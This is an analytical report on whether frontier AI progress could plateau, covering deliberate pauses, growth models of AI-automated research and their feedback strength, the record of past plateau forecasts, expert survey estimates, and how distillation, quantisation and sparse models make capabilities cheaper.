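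The two pauses lasted about 25 days in total. Even if all progress at the frontier had stopped for that long, the ECI would have been only about one point below its trend, too little to notice. The effect on OpenAI may have been larger, since the company says meeting its new security standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

Unlike a shortage of chips or power, which affects every developer to some degree, a company's pause doesn't have to include its competitors and can end as soon as the company changes its mind. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters in August that the company felt great urgency, partly to prepare for similar development elsewhere, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). A company that thinks this way has a strong reason to keep its pauses short.

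A deliberate halt would cause a plateau only if every developer near the frontier stopped for years. That would probably require law or an enforceable agreement between countries. If chip production continued during the halt, developers would have far more compute at its end than at its start, and capabilities could then jump.

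## Could AI-run research prevent a plateau?

AI systems that do AI research might offset the falling returns to compute, because each gain in ability would help them find the next. This is called recursive self-improvement (RSI), though some people apply the term to any use of AI in AI research and others only to a runaway process.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, argues that AI wouldn't need genius to prevent a plateau. Ideas as important as the transformer arrive years apart, and in between, developers scale something up, see what breaks and fix it. The paper says Claude is already good at that kind of work. Even if Claude never learned to choose good research questions, each person could direct far more research than before.

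### The growth model

The standard growth model uses the same equation as Whitfill and colleagues, with total research effort $R$ in place of experimental compute:

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} \;\propto\; R^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}$$

$A$ is software efficiency. When it doubles, a developer needs half as much training compute to reach the same capability. The exponent $\lambda$ measures how much extra effort helps, and is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work or wait for the same chips. The exponent $\beta$ measures how quickly improvements get harder to find.

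Suppose AI systems do all the research, using a fixed stock of chips. Doubling $A$ then lets the same chips do twice as much research, so $R$ is proportional to $A$. The growth rate of $A$ is proportional to $A^{\lambda-\beta}$, so each doubling of $A$ multiplies the growth rate by $2^{\lambda-\beta}$. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\beta = 1$, that factor is 0.71, so each doubling takes 1.41 times as long as the last. If $\lambda$ is greater than $\beta$, each doubling takes less time than the last. The table assumes that the first doubling takes eight months.

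| Doubling of $A$ | $\lambda = 0.5$, $\beta = 1$ | $\lambda = \beta$ | $\lambda = 1$, $\beta = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 8 months | 8 months | 8 months |
| 2nd | 11 months | 8 months | 6 months |
| 3rd | 16 months | 8 months | 4 months |
| 5th | 32 months | 8 months | 2 months |
| 10th | 15 years | 8 months | 11 days |
| All ten together | 50 years | 6.7 years | 2.2 years |

In the last column, infinitely many doublings would take only 27 months. This is hyperbolic growth, and since no real quantity becomes infinite, the equation must stop holding before then.

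With $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\beta = 1$, efficiency has no ceiling, but it rises more and more slowly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses estimates that imply a gain of about 4.5 ECI points for each doubling of $A$. At that rate, the index would rise by about six points in the first year and by about one in the tenth. Whether fully automated research leads to rapid progress therefore depends on the exponents.

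### What the laboratories have measured

Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026, and that a typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. It concedes that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. METR researcher Kwa (2026) calculates that the figure still implies more than a doubling of researchers' total output, provided the new code is as good and as concise as the old, though some of his colleagues disagree.

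Claude's progress is clearest on tasks with a fixed goal. Anthropic gives each new model the same code for training a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 achieved a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved a 52-fold speedup in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speedup.

Research judgement is harder to test. Anthropic found 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, and had several models propose a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's choice 64% of the time, up from 51% for Opus 4.5. The results show that newer models have improved, but not that they have better judgement than researchers, because Anthropic picked moments when the researchers had chosen badly.

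Anthropic also tracks how much of its AI research and development Claude does, on a scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL4, Claude completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that 26% of the work was at AL4 in August, up from less than 1% in February, and that none had reached AL5. The 26% share doesn't measure how much faster research goes. If that part of the work took no time and the rest took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. Claude also speeds up much of the rest, so the real figure could be higher.

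In August, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). METR's November study of Anthropic found progress at 1.9 times the earlier rate. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, according to passages quoted by the economics blogger Noah Smith in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* On those figures, progress without AI's contribution would have been about 1.2 times the earlier rate, so AI made it about 1.6 times as fast, which is consistent with Anthropic's August statement.

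A few days before METR's study came out, Anthropic told prospective investors that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee, reports this. It also reports an objection to the study, which is that Anthropic's spending on compute has grown even faster than its models' capabilities. METR's check on training compute only partly addresses this objection, because extra chips for experiments can also speed up research.

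OpenAI said in September that it had built an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. But a person had to step in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully, and the agents did very little high-level planning. OpenAI expects compute to become a more important limit as other bottlenecks ease.

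### How strong is the feedback?

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether better AI raises research effort enough to sustain an acceleration without more people or chips. They calculate the strength of the feedback loop by multiplying three quantities:

- **The return to research**, which is $\lambda/\beta$ in the model above. They estimate it at about 1, because software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year.
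- **The gain in capability from better software.** This is the 4.5 ECI points per doubling of $A$.
- **The gain in research effort from better AI.** This is the hardest to measure.

If the product is above 1, the acceleration sustains itself. With a return of 1, research effort has to double each time $A$ doubles, which is every 4.5 ECI points, or grow about 15% per point.

One estimate of how close Anthropic is compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much as they would without AI. If AI made no difference to output in early 2025, that fourfold increase works out to about 9% per point, well short of 15%. The table shows how the result changes with the productivity gain and the speed of software progress.

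| Gain in research effort over 16 ECI points | Gain per point | Loop strength if $A$ triples each year | Loop strength if $A$ grows tenfold each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 2.5% | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| 2-fold | 4.3% | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| 4-fold | 8.7% | 0.56 | 1.18 |

Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that puts software progress at tenfold a year. Combined with a fourfold gain in effort, that would take the loop past the threshold. But tenfold software progress and fourfold growth in training compute would together imply a gain of about 24 ECI points a year, and the record has risen by about 14. Threefold software progress would imply about 16, which fits much better.

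The fourfold gain is also very likely an overestimate, according to Cunningham and colleagues. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size, coarse questions and framing.

In September, Naam estimated that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Under Cunningham and colleagues' formula, that would mean AI had raised research effort only 1.3- to 1.6-fold. This is far below what Anthropic's staff reported, but it fits the company's statement that its research wasn't yet going twice as fast.

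All these figures are averages over more than a year, and the loop may have strengthened recently. If research effort had doubled over just the latest four points, for example, the gain would be 17% per point, above the threshold. In a July note on the paper, METR (2026) calls the calibration "very loose" and says a long, rapid acceleration can't be ruled out. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, finds suggestive evidence of increasing returns but warns that it rests on weak data and misspecified models.

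Even below the threshold, a loop with a strength of 0.5 would eventually make software progress twice as fast as it would be without the loop, given the same steady growth in researchers and chips. If those inputs stopped growing, each doubling would take 1.41 times as long as the last when $\beta$ is 1, compared with twice as long without the loop. AI-run research at roughly its present strength could therefore postpone a plateau and make the slowdown more gradual, but it couldn't maintain the old pace of progress on its own.

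### Diminishing gains from parallel agents

An AI company can run thousands of copies of a model at once, so it matters a lot whether twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. In October, Naam compared the assumptions in several models of self-improvement with experiments on teams of AI agents. In one model, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson assume that twice as many researchers produce twice as many papers, which means $\lambda = 1$. Alan Chan and colleagues assume that doubling research labour makes software improve 2.6 times as fast, which means $\lambda \approx 1.4$.

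The experiments show much smaller gains. Naam finds that extra agents help solve many problems faster, but add less and less to a team's ability to solve harder ones. In the clearest evidence from larger teams, doubling the number of agents adds at best a fixed amount to performance, and sometimes the gains shrink or stop. Even if output followed a power law with an exponent of 0.1, doubling it would require 1,024 times as many agents. In *Lossy self-improvement*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert also expects diminishing returns, because adding agents and compute to a problem produces more repetition and waste.

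If these results carry over to AI research, $\lambda$ is small for large teams and the loop dies out. But it is far from certain that they do, because Naam measures how well a team solves hard problems, while $\lambda$ describes the output of a whole research programme, which can assign its agents to thousands of separate ideas. Naam himself says that independent jobs can scale in proportion to the number of agents. He also extends his comparison from 100 agents to a billion, far beyond what the experiments can support.

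His classification of returns also depends on the scale used to measure capability. Ten times the compute adds about 15 points to the ECI, which is a logarithmic return. Cunningham and colleagues measure capability as $e^{\text{ECI}}$, and on that scale the same data follow a power law with an exponent of 6.5, which would count as accelerating returns. The choice of scale doesn't change their loop strength, because the gain in research effort per unit of capability changes to compensate, so a flattening curve of scores doesn't by itself show that the loop is weak.

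Naam also compares OpenAI's use of AI tokens per researcher, which rose 124-fold, with the number of experiments per researcher, which rose only 1.6-fold. The token figure is a problem because researchers started from very low use, so even a modest change in how they work would produce a huge multiple. The number of experiments also doesn't measure whether they were better chosen. On the other hand, OpenAI's compute grew over the same period, so some of the 1.6-fold increase may not have come from agents.

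Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster whom Smith quotes, thinks AI will progress in AI research as it has in mathematics. In 2023, models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 about 10,000 OpenAI agents produced a proof on the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems, in 88 hours. He argues that AI research also rewards persistence and has many easy improvements left to find. The comparison is good for work that a computer can check quickly, such as making code run faster. It is weaker for new training methods, which may need an expensive training run before anyone knows whether they work.

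### Why runaway growth would become an S-curve

Even if the loop passed the threshold, it might not stay above it. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help with some parts of model development more than others, which could produce "growth spurts" that end when the parts it helps less become the bottleneck. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training. If AI makes one almost free and leaves the other unchanged, overall efficiency can at most double.

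Better software may also need more compute to be useful. An appendix to their paper illustrates this with a deliberately extreme formula, in which $C$ is capability and $T$ is training compute:

$$C = \min(A, T)\cdot T$$

With $T$ fixed at 1,000, raising $A$ from 100 to 1,000 increases capability tenfold, and raising it further has no effect. If the real relationship were this strict, even brilliant AI-run research couldn't prevent a plateau once compute stopped growing. It is probably less strict, but Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that software progress has been faster at large scales than at small ones. If AI companies earn more as their models improve, they can buy more chips, but this wider feedback loop is slower, and the calibration leaves it out.

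Time is another constraint. In the fastest column of the first table, the 21st doubling would take less than six hours, far less than a frontier training run today. Ord shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that growth towards infinity in finite time requires the time for each cycle of the loop to shrink rapidly towards zero. Growth could still be faster than exponential if cycle times didn't shrink that way.

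Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) think frictions like these would turn hyperbolic growth into an S-curve, since growth in finite natural systems usually slows long before it approaches infinity. They don't know when this would happen in automated AI research, because the automation has only just begun. Their Google DeepMind report on AI beyond human level, *From AGI to ASI*, recommends tracking both the automation and the frictions.

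According to *The AI explosion might never happen*, Davidson put the chance of a runaway loop driven by software alone at about 65%, and his median guess was that it would bring a 100- to 1,000-fold improvement before ending. In the fastest scenario, software efficiency would rise a hundredfold in about 25 months and a thousandfold in about 26. A plateau after that would leave the world with far more capable systems than a plateau now, and very little time to prepare for them.

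## How have plateau predictions fared, and how likely is one now?

Commentators have announced a wall or a levelling-off in AI at least four times since 2022. Most made a claim about one way of improving models and then extended it to AI progress as a whole. The narrow claims have held up much better than the broad ones.

### Marcus's wall

In March 2022, Gary Marcus wrote in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, an essay for the magazine Nautilus, that "we may already be running into scaling limits in deep learning". He and a colleague had tested GPT-3, the best-known language model at the time, with a story about someone who pours a spoonful of grape juice into cranberry juice. GPT-3 continued the story by having the person drink the mixture and die. Marcus also cited research in which models larger than GPT-3 had started to falter on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. He argued that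 scaling laws are only observations, and that they measure how well a model predicts words, not how well it understands them.

Marcus's essay quickly failed as a forecast. GPT-4 came out a year later, and models have kept improving since. Reasoning, one of the abilities he listed, became a main source of the gains. His complaint about truthfulness has held up better, since models were still making things up in 2025, and he was right about what scaling laws measure. In a later interview with Communications of the ACM, he said the essay explained why scaling wouldn't lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do. Nobody has refuted that claim, but the essay also said that returns might already be diminishing.

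### The pre-training reports of late 2024

In November 2024, Reuters reported that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and a leading advocate of scaling, thought the results from scaling up pre-training had plateaued. Around the same time, The Information reported that Orion, OpenAI's next big model, improved on its predecessor far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. The Obsolete Newsletter, which quotes both reports, points out that Sutskever's new company had much less money than its rivals, so he had an incentive to play down scale.

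The reports were largely right about pre-training. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Until then, the top score among non-reasoning models on Epoch's index had risen less than half as fast as the top score overall has risen since reasoning models arrived. This is a slowdown relative to other methods, and it doesn't show that pre-training had stopped working. According to Mowshowitz's *AI #196* (2026), OpenAI has since published how its pre-training error has improved over time and asked other developers to do the same. If they do, outsiders will be able to check the next claim that pre-training is slowing.

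The newsletter didn't conclude that deep learning as a whole had reached its limit, because o1 had shown another way to improve. It quoted an OpenAI researcher who said that letting a poker bot think for 20 seconds helped as much as making the model 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer. The newsletter still predicted that AI would improve more slowly than it had over the previous dozen years. On Epoch's index, which goes back only to 2023, progress sped up instead.

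### The bear case

In *A Bear Case*, a March 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, Thane Ruthenis made a broader and more detailed forecast. He expected no known method to lead to AGI. He thought larger models would bring subtle improvements and meaningless jumps in benchmark scores, reinforcement learning wouldn't generalise much beyond work with easily checked answers, and reports of AI making discoveries on its own would prove misleading or cherry-picked. He still expected language models to be useful tools throughout the economy by the 2030s, and he thought someone would find the missing ideas in roughly 5 to 15 years, so he wasn't predicting a permanent plateau.

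His claim about reinforcement learning has the most support. In METR's November tests, models did worse on work that called for judgement, and Mowshowitz still considers them "remarkably bad" at writing. His claim that agents were as bad at staying on target as in the days of GPT-3.5 has held up much less well. He objected that METR's tasks were too clean to show otherwise, but OpenAI's agents now finish some real four-to-eight-hour research tasks without help.

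Ruthenis was also wrong about discoveries, at least in mathematics. Mowshowitz reports that Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, and that Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the computer-checkable proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Ruthenis hadn't expected AI to solve mathematics, but he allowed for it and wrote that his other predictions might no longer hold if it did. However, proofs are easy to check, so success in mathematics doesn't show that reinforcement learning works equally well elsewhere.

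### The reaction to GPT-5

GPT-5 disappointed many people in August 2025. Marcus called it "overdue, overhyped, and underwhelming". In *What if AI Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?*, a summary of his New Yorker essay, Cal Newport asked whether current AI was "basically as good as it’s going to be for a while". He argued that pre-training had produced the leaps to GPT-3 and GPT-4, and that companies turned to post-training when pre-training stopped producing such leaps. He thought post-training could improve products incrementally but couldn't produce more large leaps.

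Newport was right about the change in methods but drew the wrong conclusion from it. GPT-5 beat the June record on Epoch's index by only 2.5 points, almost exactly two months' gain at the trend rate. But a series of small gains had put it 24 points above GPT-4, which anyone who compared GPT-5 only with the model before it would have missed. By the following June, the record had risen another 12.5 points.

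Ryan Greenblatt made a more careful update in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). At the start of 2025, he had thought AI might reach an eight-hour time horizon by August. GPT-5's was a little over two hours. He therefore lowered his probability that AI could do all AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%, and by the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%. He expected time horizons to double about every 170 days.

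Starting from GPT-5's horizon on METR's newer tasks, that rate would have given a horizon of just over seven hours by February 2026. METR measured 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval starting at 5.3 hours, so Greenblatt's forecast was probably too slow but not clearly wrong. He underestimated progress again in 2026. According to Mowshowitz, he expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, well below METR's estimate for Anthropic.

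### Forecasts that were too fast

Forecasts of very fast progress have failed too. In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years, and that people should stop training them. Six years later, as Marcus pointed out in his essay, AI hadn't replaced a single radiologist. A commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030* notes that Elon Musk said almost every year from 2015 to 2025 that full self-driving was about a year away. The same commenter recalls that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in 2023 that something like AGI was two to three years away. That period has passed, and OpenAI's best agents still fail at more than half of two-to-four-hour research tasks when working alone.

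Anthropic's official forecast can't be scored yet. In March 2025, the company told the White House's science office that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. Its definition, quoted in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, requires AI to match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. The forecast looks much better for mathematics than for research in general.

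Over the past 18 months, though, forecasters have mostly underestimated AI progress. Benjamin Todd compared forecasts with results in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) and found that the general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, had underestimated AI the most. The table includes some of his comparisons and three from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*.

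| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics problems), end of 2025 | 40% (survey median) | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks), end of 2025 | 60% (survey median) | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity), end of 2025 | 62% (survey median) | 82% |
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming), end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
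| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July |
| AI solves a problem like the Millennium Prize problems | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 researchers) | Apparently September 2026 |

Todd says his early forecasts were too low because he couldn't tell in early 2025 whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old rate and the new one. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. What they said would happen within six months tended to take six to 18. *AI 2027*, which many readers considered extreme, described capabilities advancing only slightly faster than they did, and its revenue forecast was too low. Most forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP and employment so far.

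In an earlier forecasting tournament, from 2022, experts also underestimated progress on three language and mathematics benchmarks, and superforecasters underestimated it even more, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* But many of these misses share a cause, the arrival of reasoning models, so the table contains far fewer independent tests than rows. If reasoning models had arrived two years later, some of the same forecasters might now look too optimistic.

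### Current estimates

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a panel of AI experts and superforecasters. In 2025 it asked them to predict what share of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" progress best described the world. In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant but doesn't transform the world. In the rapid one, it outcompetes any human software engineer and independently finds new cures for cancer. The average expert expected 28% of panelists to choose "slow" and 23% to choose "rapid", according to the technology writer Irving Wladawsky-Berger (2025).

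These figures are predictions of how the panel will vote, not probabilities, although the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* presented them as probabilities until a reader objected. An expert who is certain that 28% of the panel will choose "slow" is also certain that "slow" won't get the most votes. The slow scenario also isn't a plateau, although it was the closest option both for someone who expected AI to stop improving and for someone who expected modest gains.

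The panel's forecasts for METR's time horizon address the question more directly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers from April and May, when the survey's baseline was a horizon of 1.5 hours at 80% success. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 and gave even odds of reaching eight hours by 2030. Reaching 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 requires a doubling about every seven months. Growth from there to eight hours by 2030 would slow to more than two years per doubling.

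Taken literally, the experts' median forecasts predicted a severe slowdown from 2027. The experts may not have meant to predict one, since the medians of two separate questions don't necessarily describe a future that any single panelist expects. The superforecasters gave 2028 for the eight-hour mark, which implies a milder slowdown. The survey was also out of date before it closed, because METR had by then credited Claude Mythos with 3 hours and 6 minutes.

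The median expert in the same survey gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most panelists will agree that AGI exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. To meet the survey's demanding definition of AGI, a commercially available system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, and cost no more than five times as much as a person.

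A forecaster can expect AGI to arrive late without expecting a plateau. For example, they might think AGI requires a time horizon as long as a whole career, about 65,000 working hours, which is 12 doublings from the 16 hours that Mythos reached at 50% success. If each doubling takes two years, AGI arrives in 2050 even though progress never stops. The date can also be late because a single occupation lags behind, or because the last few tasks remain too expensive. The remaining 20% also covers bans, wars and a panel that can't agree, so it isn't the probability of a plateau.

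In *Experts Concerned That AI Progress Could Be Speeding Toward a Sudden Wall*, Landymore quotes Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of deep learning, as seeing "a clear possibility that we will hit a wall" if researchers meet an unforeseen difficulty and don't solve it quickly. But Bengio expects progress to continue and calls a wall a "minority scenario", which implies only that he thinks its probability is below one half. Yann LeCun doubts that language models can lead to truly advanced AI and favours "world models" trained on physical data. If he is right, language models could level off while AI as a whole continues to improve by another route. Ord's analysis of reinforcement learning points towards a slowdown more than a complete stop.

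None of these three gives a number. One reply under *A Bear Case* comes close. Its writer said that language models had already realised most of their potential for general reasoning with GPT-3.5 and were levelling off, but left a 20% chance that someone could still build a self-improving system from them. That leaves about 80% for all outcomes in which language models don't lead to runaway progress, including those without a plateau.

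At the other extreme, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect AI that can replace all of a company's AI researchers in 2027. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. METR's report on Anthropic was the biggest reason for their update. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4% chance of an acceleration as large as the one they infer from that report. Because the model gave such low odds to what they now think has happened, its forecasts for next year may also be wrong, in either direction.

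Their forecast for AI researchers assumes that nobody deliberately slows development, which is now less safe to assume. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published proposals for slowing it, and Anthropic has postponed training its next generation of models by at least six weeks, to January, according to Világgazdaság's *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia?* (2026), a Hungarian business report. The report adds that shareholders may not mind, because slower development could improve Anthropic's margins. Only 27% of the $8.9 billion that the company spent on compute in the first half of 2026 went towards paid use.

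### What the failed calls are worth as evidence

These failures don't show that the next plateau call will fail too, because every premature call will fail even if a plateau eventually comes. Suppose one person thinks that AI will level off in 2029, and another thinks that it won't before 2050. Both expected progress to continue through 2022, 2024 and 2026, so the fact that it did gives no reason to prefer one view to the other (the likelihood ratio between them is 1).

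*Yes, AI Continues to Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI* quotes the investor Paul Graham, who found that some people inside AI companies believe AGI needs several new discoveries and expect to make them because of the past rate of discovery. That rate is better evidence against a plateau than a list of failed plateau predictions, because it concerns the process that produces progress. But relying on it assumes that new discoveries won't become harder to make or more expensive to test.

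The record shows that neither a disappointing release nor a slowdown in a single training method is enough to show that the frontier has stalled. Arguments about the cost of further progress are largely untested, because most concern future years. Another commenter on Ruthenis's essay expects a slowdown between 2028 and 2034, even if AI is a much greater commercial success, because each step in scaling costs so much more than the last. That forecast fits the estimates for chips and investment far better than predictions of a plateau in 2022 or 2025 did. On current evidence, a plateau in 2027 would be surprising unless developers chose one. A plateau around 2030 would be less surprising, though a slowdown would still be more likely.

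## How do frontier capabilities become cheap?

In November 2022, a model as good as GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens. By October 2024, a model at the same level cost $0.07, over 280 times less, according to Stanford figures quoted in PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*. This catch-up progress, in which an existing capability becomes cheaper to reach, could continue after the frontier had stalled.

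*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) describes the two main causes with a pair of functions, which combine into

$$p = f_a\big(f_h(i)\big)$$

Here $i$ is the money a developer spends on training, $f_h$ gives the number of operations that money buys, and $f_a$ gives the performance $p$ that those operations produce. Better chips raise $f_h$ and better methods raise $f_a$. A developer can use either improvement to reach a higher $p$ or to reach the same $p$ for less money, but in a plateau only the savings are still possible.

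### Distillation

Researchers call the stronger model in distillation the teacher and the one that learns from it the student. A developer typically goes through four steps:

1. Choose prompts that exercise the skill it wants, such as programming tasks or mathematics problems.
2. Run them through the teacher and save the answers, along with the step-by-step reasoning if the teacher shows it.
3. Throw out bad answers, by comparing them with known solutions, running the code or asking another model to grade them.
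4. Train the student to predict the saved text, one token at a time.

A developer that holds the teacher's weights can also use more than the text. Before writing each token, the teacher assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Let $p(v)$ be the teacher's probability for token $v$, $q(v)$ the student's, and $v^*$ the token the teacher actually wrote. The student's error at that point is then one of these:

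$$L_{\text{full}} = -\sum_v p(v)\log q(v), \qquad L_{\text{text}} = -\log q(v^*)$$

Suppose the teacher is completing "The capital of Australia is" and gives Canberra 90%, Sydney 5% and Oslo almost nothing. The text shows only "Canberra", while the full probabilities also show that Sydney is a much more plausible mistake than Oslo. If the teacher picks its tokens at random according to $p$, the average of $L_{\text{text}}$ equals $L_{\text{full}}$, so both methods train the student towards the same probabilities, but learning from text needs more examples. Outsiders who distil a closed model mostly have to use text, because its developer normally gives them few or no probabilities.

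The best-known demonstration came in January 2025, when the Chinese developer DeepSeek released six smaller models alongside its reasoning model R1. It made them by training existing Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1. According to DeepSeek's paper on R1, the version with 32 billion parameters solved 72.6% of the problems on the 2024 AIME contest, compared with 79.8% for R1, which has 671 billion parameters. DeepSeek also trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with reinforcement learning instead of R1's examples, and it solved only 47%. Learning from R1's reasoning worked much better than reinforcement learning on the smaller model, although a longer run might have narrowed the gap.

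The smallest of the six, with 1.5 billion parameters, kept some abilities much better than others. It scored 83.9% on MATH-500, an easier set of mathematics problems, compared with R1's 97.3%. It scored only 33.8% on GPQA Diamond's science questions, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, while R1 scored 71.5%. A small model can apparently learn to work through a problem without having room for all the facts a scientist needs. DeepSeek started from a Qwen model that specialised in mathematics, which probably exaggerates the contrast.

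*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande et al., 2023) found a similar limit in open models trained on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters thought these models' answers were about as good as ChatGPT's, but targeted tests showed little improvement on tasks that the training examples didn't cover. The models had learned ChatGPT's confident style more than its knowledge. Reasoning models provide better training data than ChatGPT did because they show more of how they reach an answer. But a model trained on another's answers can still match it on popular benchmarks and fall well short of it elsewhere, so the price of reaching a given benchmark score probably overstates how cheap the original model's full range of abilities has become.

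### Anthropic's accusation

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of secretly distilling Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the developers allegedly went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

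| Developer | Exchanges | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agents, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding agents, tool use |

DeepSeek also asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished response, which would produce training examples with the steps included. It had Claude grade answers against a rubric too, so that the grades could serve as rewards for reinforcement learning. A student model that learns from grades writes its own answers, and it could in principle become better than its grader. Anthropic also says that when it released a new Claude model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

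Lichtenberg (2026), reporting for Fortune, places the accusation in a long-running debate about what separates fraud from standard industry practice. Anthropic calls distillation "widely used and legitimate", since developers routinely distil their own models into cheaper versions, but it accuses these three of using fake accounts and breaking its terms of service and regional restrictions.

Anthropic claims that the three developers' rapid advances "depend in significant part on capabilities extracted from American models", but it doesn't estimate how large that part is. It attributes the campaigns to them mostly on the basis of IP addresses and request metadata, which outsiders can't inspect. It also has an interest in the claim, because it uses the campaigns to argue for export controls on chips.

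Judging by these counts, the importance of distillation seems to have varied a lot between labs. The 150,000 exchanges attributed to DeepSeek are less than a fifth of the examples it had used a year earlier to train the smaller R1 models, so they are unlikely to explain most of what its models can do. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would come to 26 billion tokens if they averaged 2,000 tokens each, which is only a guess. That is about 2% of Chinchilla's training data, far too little to replace pre-training but a lot for teaching a finished model to write code and use tools.

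### Cheaper ways to run a model

Quantisation stores each parameter in fewer bits. A model with 4 bits per parameter instead of 16 needs a quarter of the memory for its weights. It also tends to run faster, because chips spend much of their time fetching parameters from memory. Using fewer bits introduces rounding error, which usually does little damage at first, but the damage grows quickly when very few bits are left.

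Another way to cut costs is to use a sparse model, also known as a mixture of experts. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B has about 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token. That cuts the calculations roughly tenfold, though the whole model still has to fit in memory. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) compared the cheapest open-weight models at each level of accuracy on GPQA Diamond. Most of those at moderate and high cost were mixture-of-experts models. Ordinary models, which use all their parameters for every token, were the cheapest at low accuracy but levelled off at about 60%. The mixture-of-experts models were often newer, so other improvements may account for part of their lead.

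Gundlach and colleagues also tried to separate the causes of falling costs. They multiplied each model's token prices by the tokens it used on a benchmark, then estimated how fast the cost of a given score fell between April 2024 and November 2025. Anyone can offer an open-weight model as a service, so they assumed that competition keeps its price close to the cost of running it. If costs fell faster across all models than across open-weight models, the difference would then reflect shrinking profit margins. They subtracted that difference and the fall in chip prices, and attributed the rest of the decline to better methods.

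| Source of the yearly fall in cost | GPQA Diamond | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | 1.2× | 2.5× |
| Cheaper chips | 1.4× | 1.4× |
| Better methods, including distillation | 3.2× | 3.3× |
| All three multiplied together | 5.3× | 11.7× |

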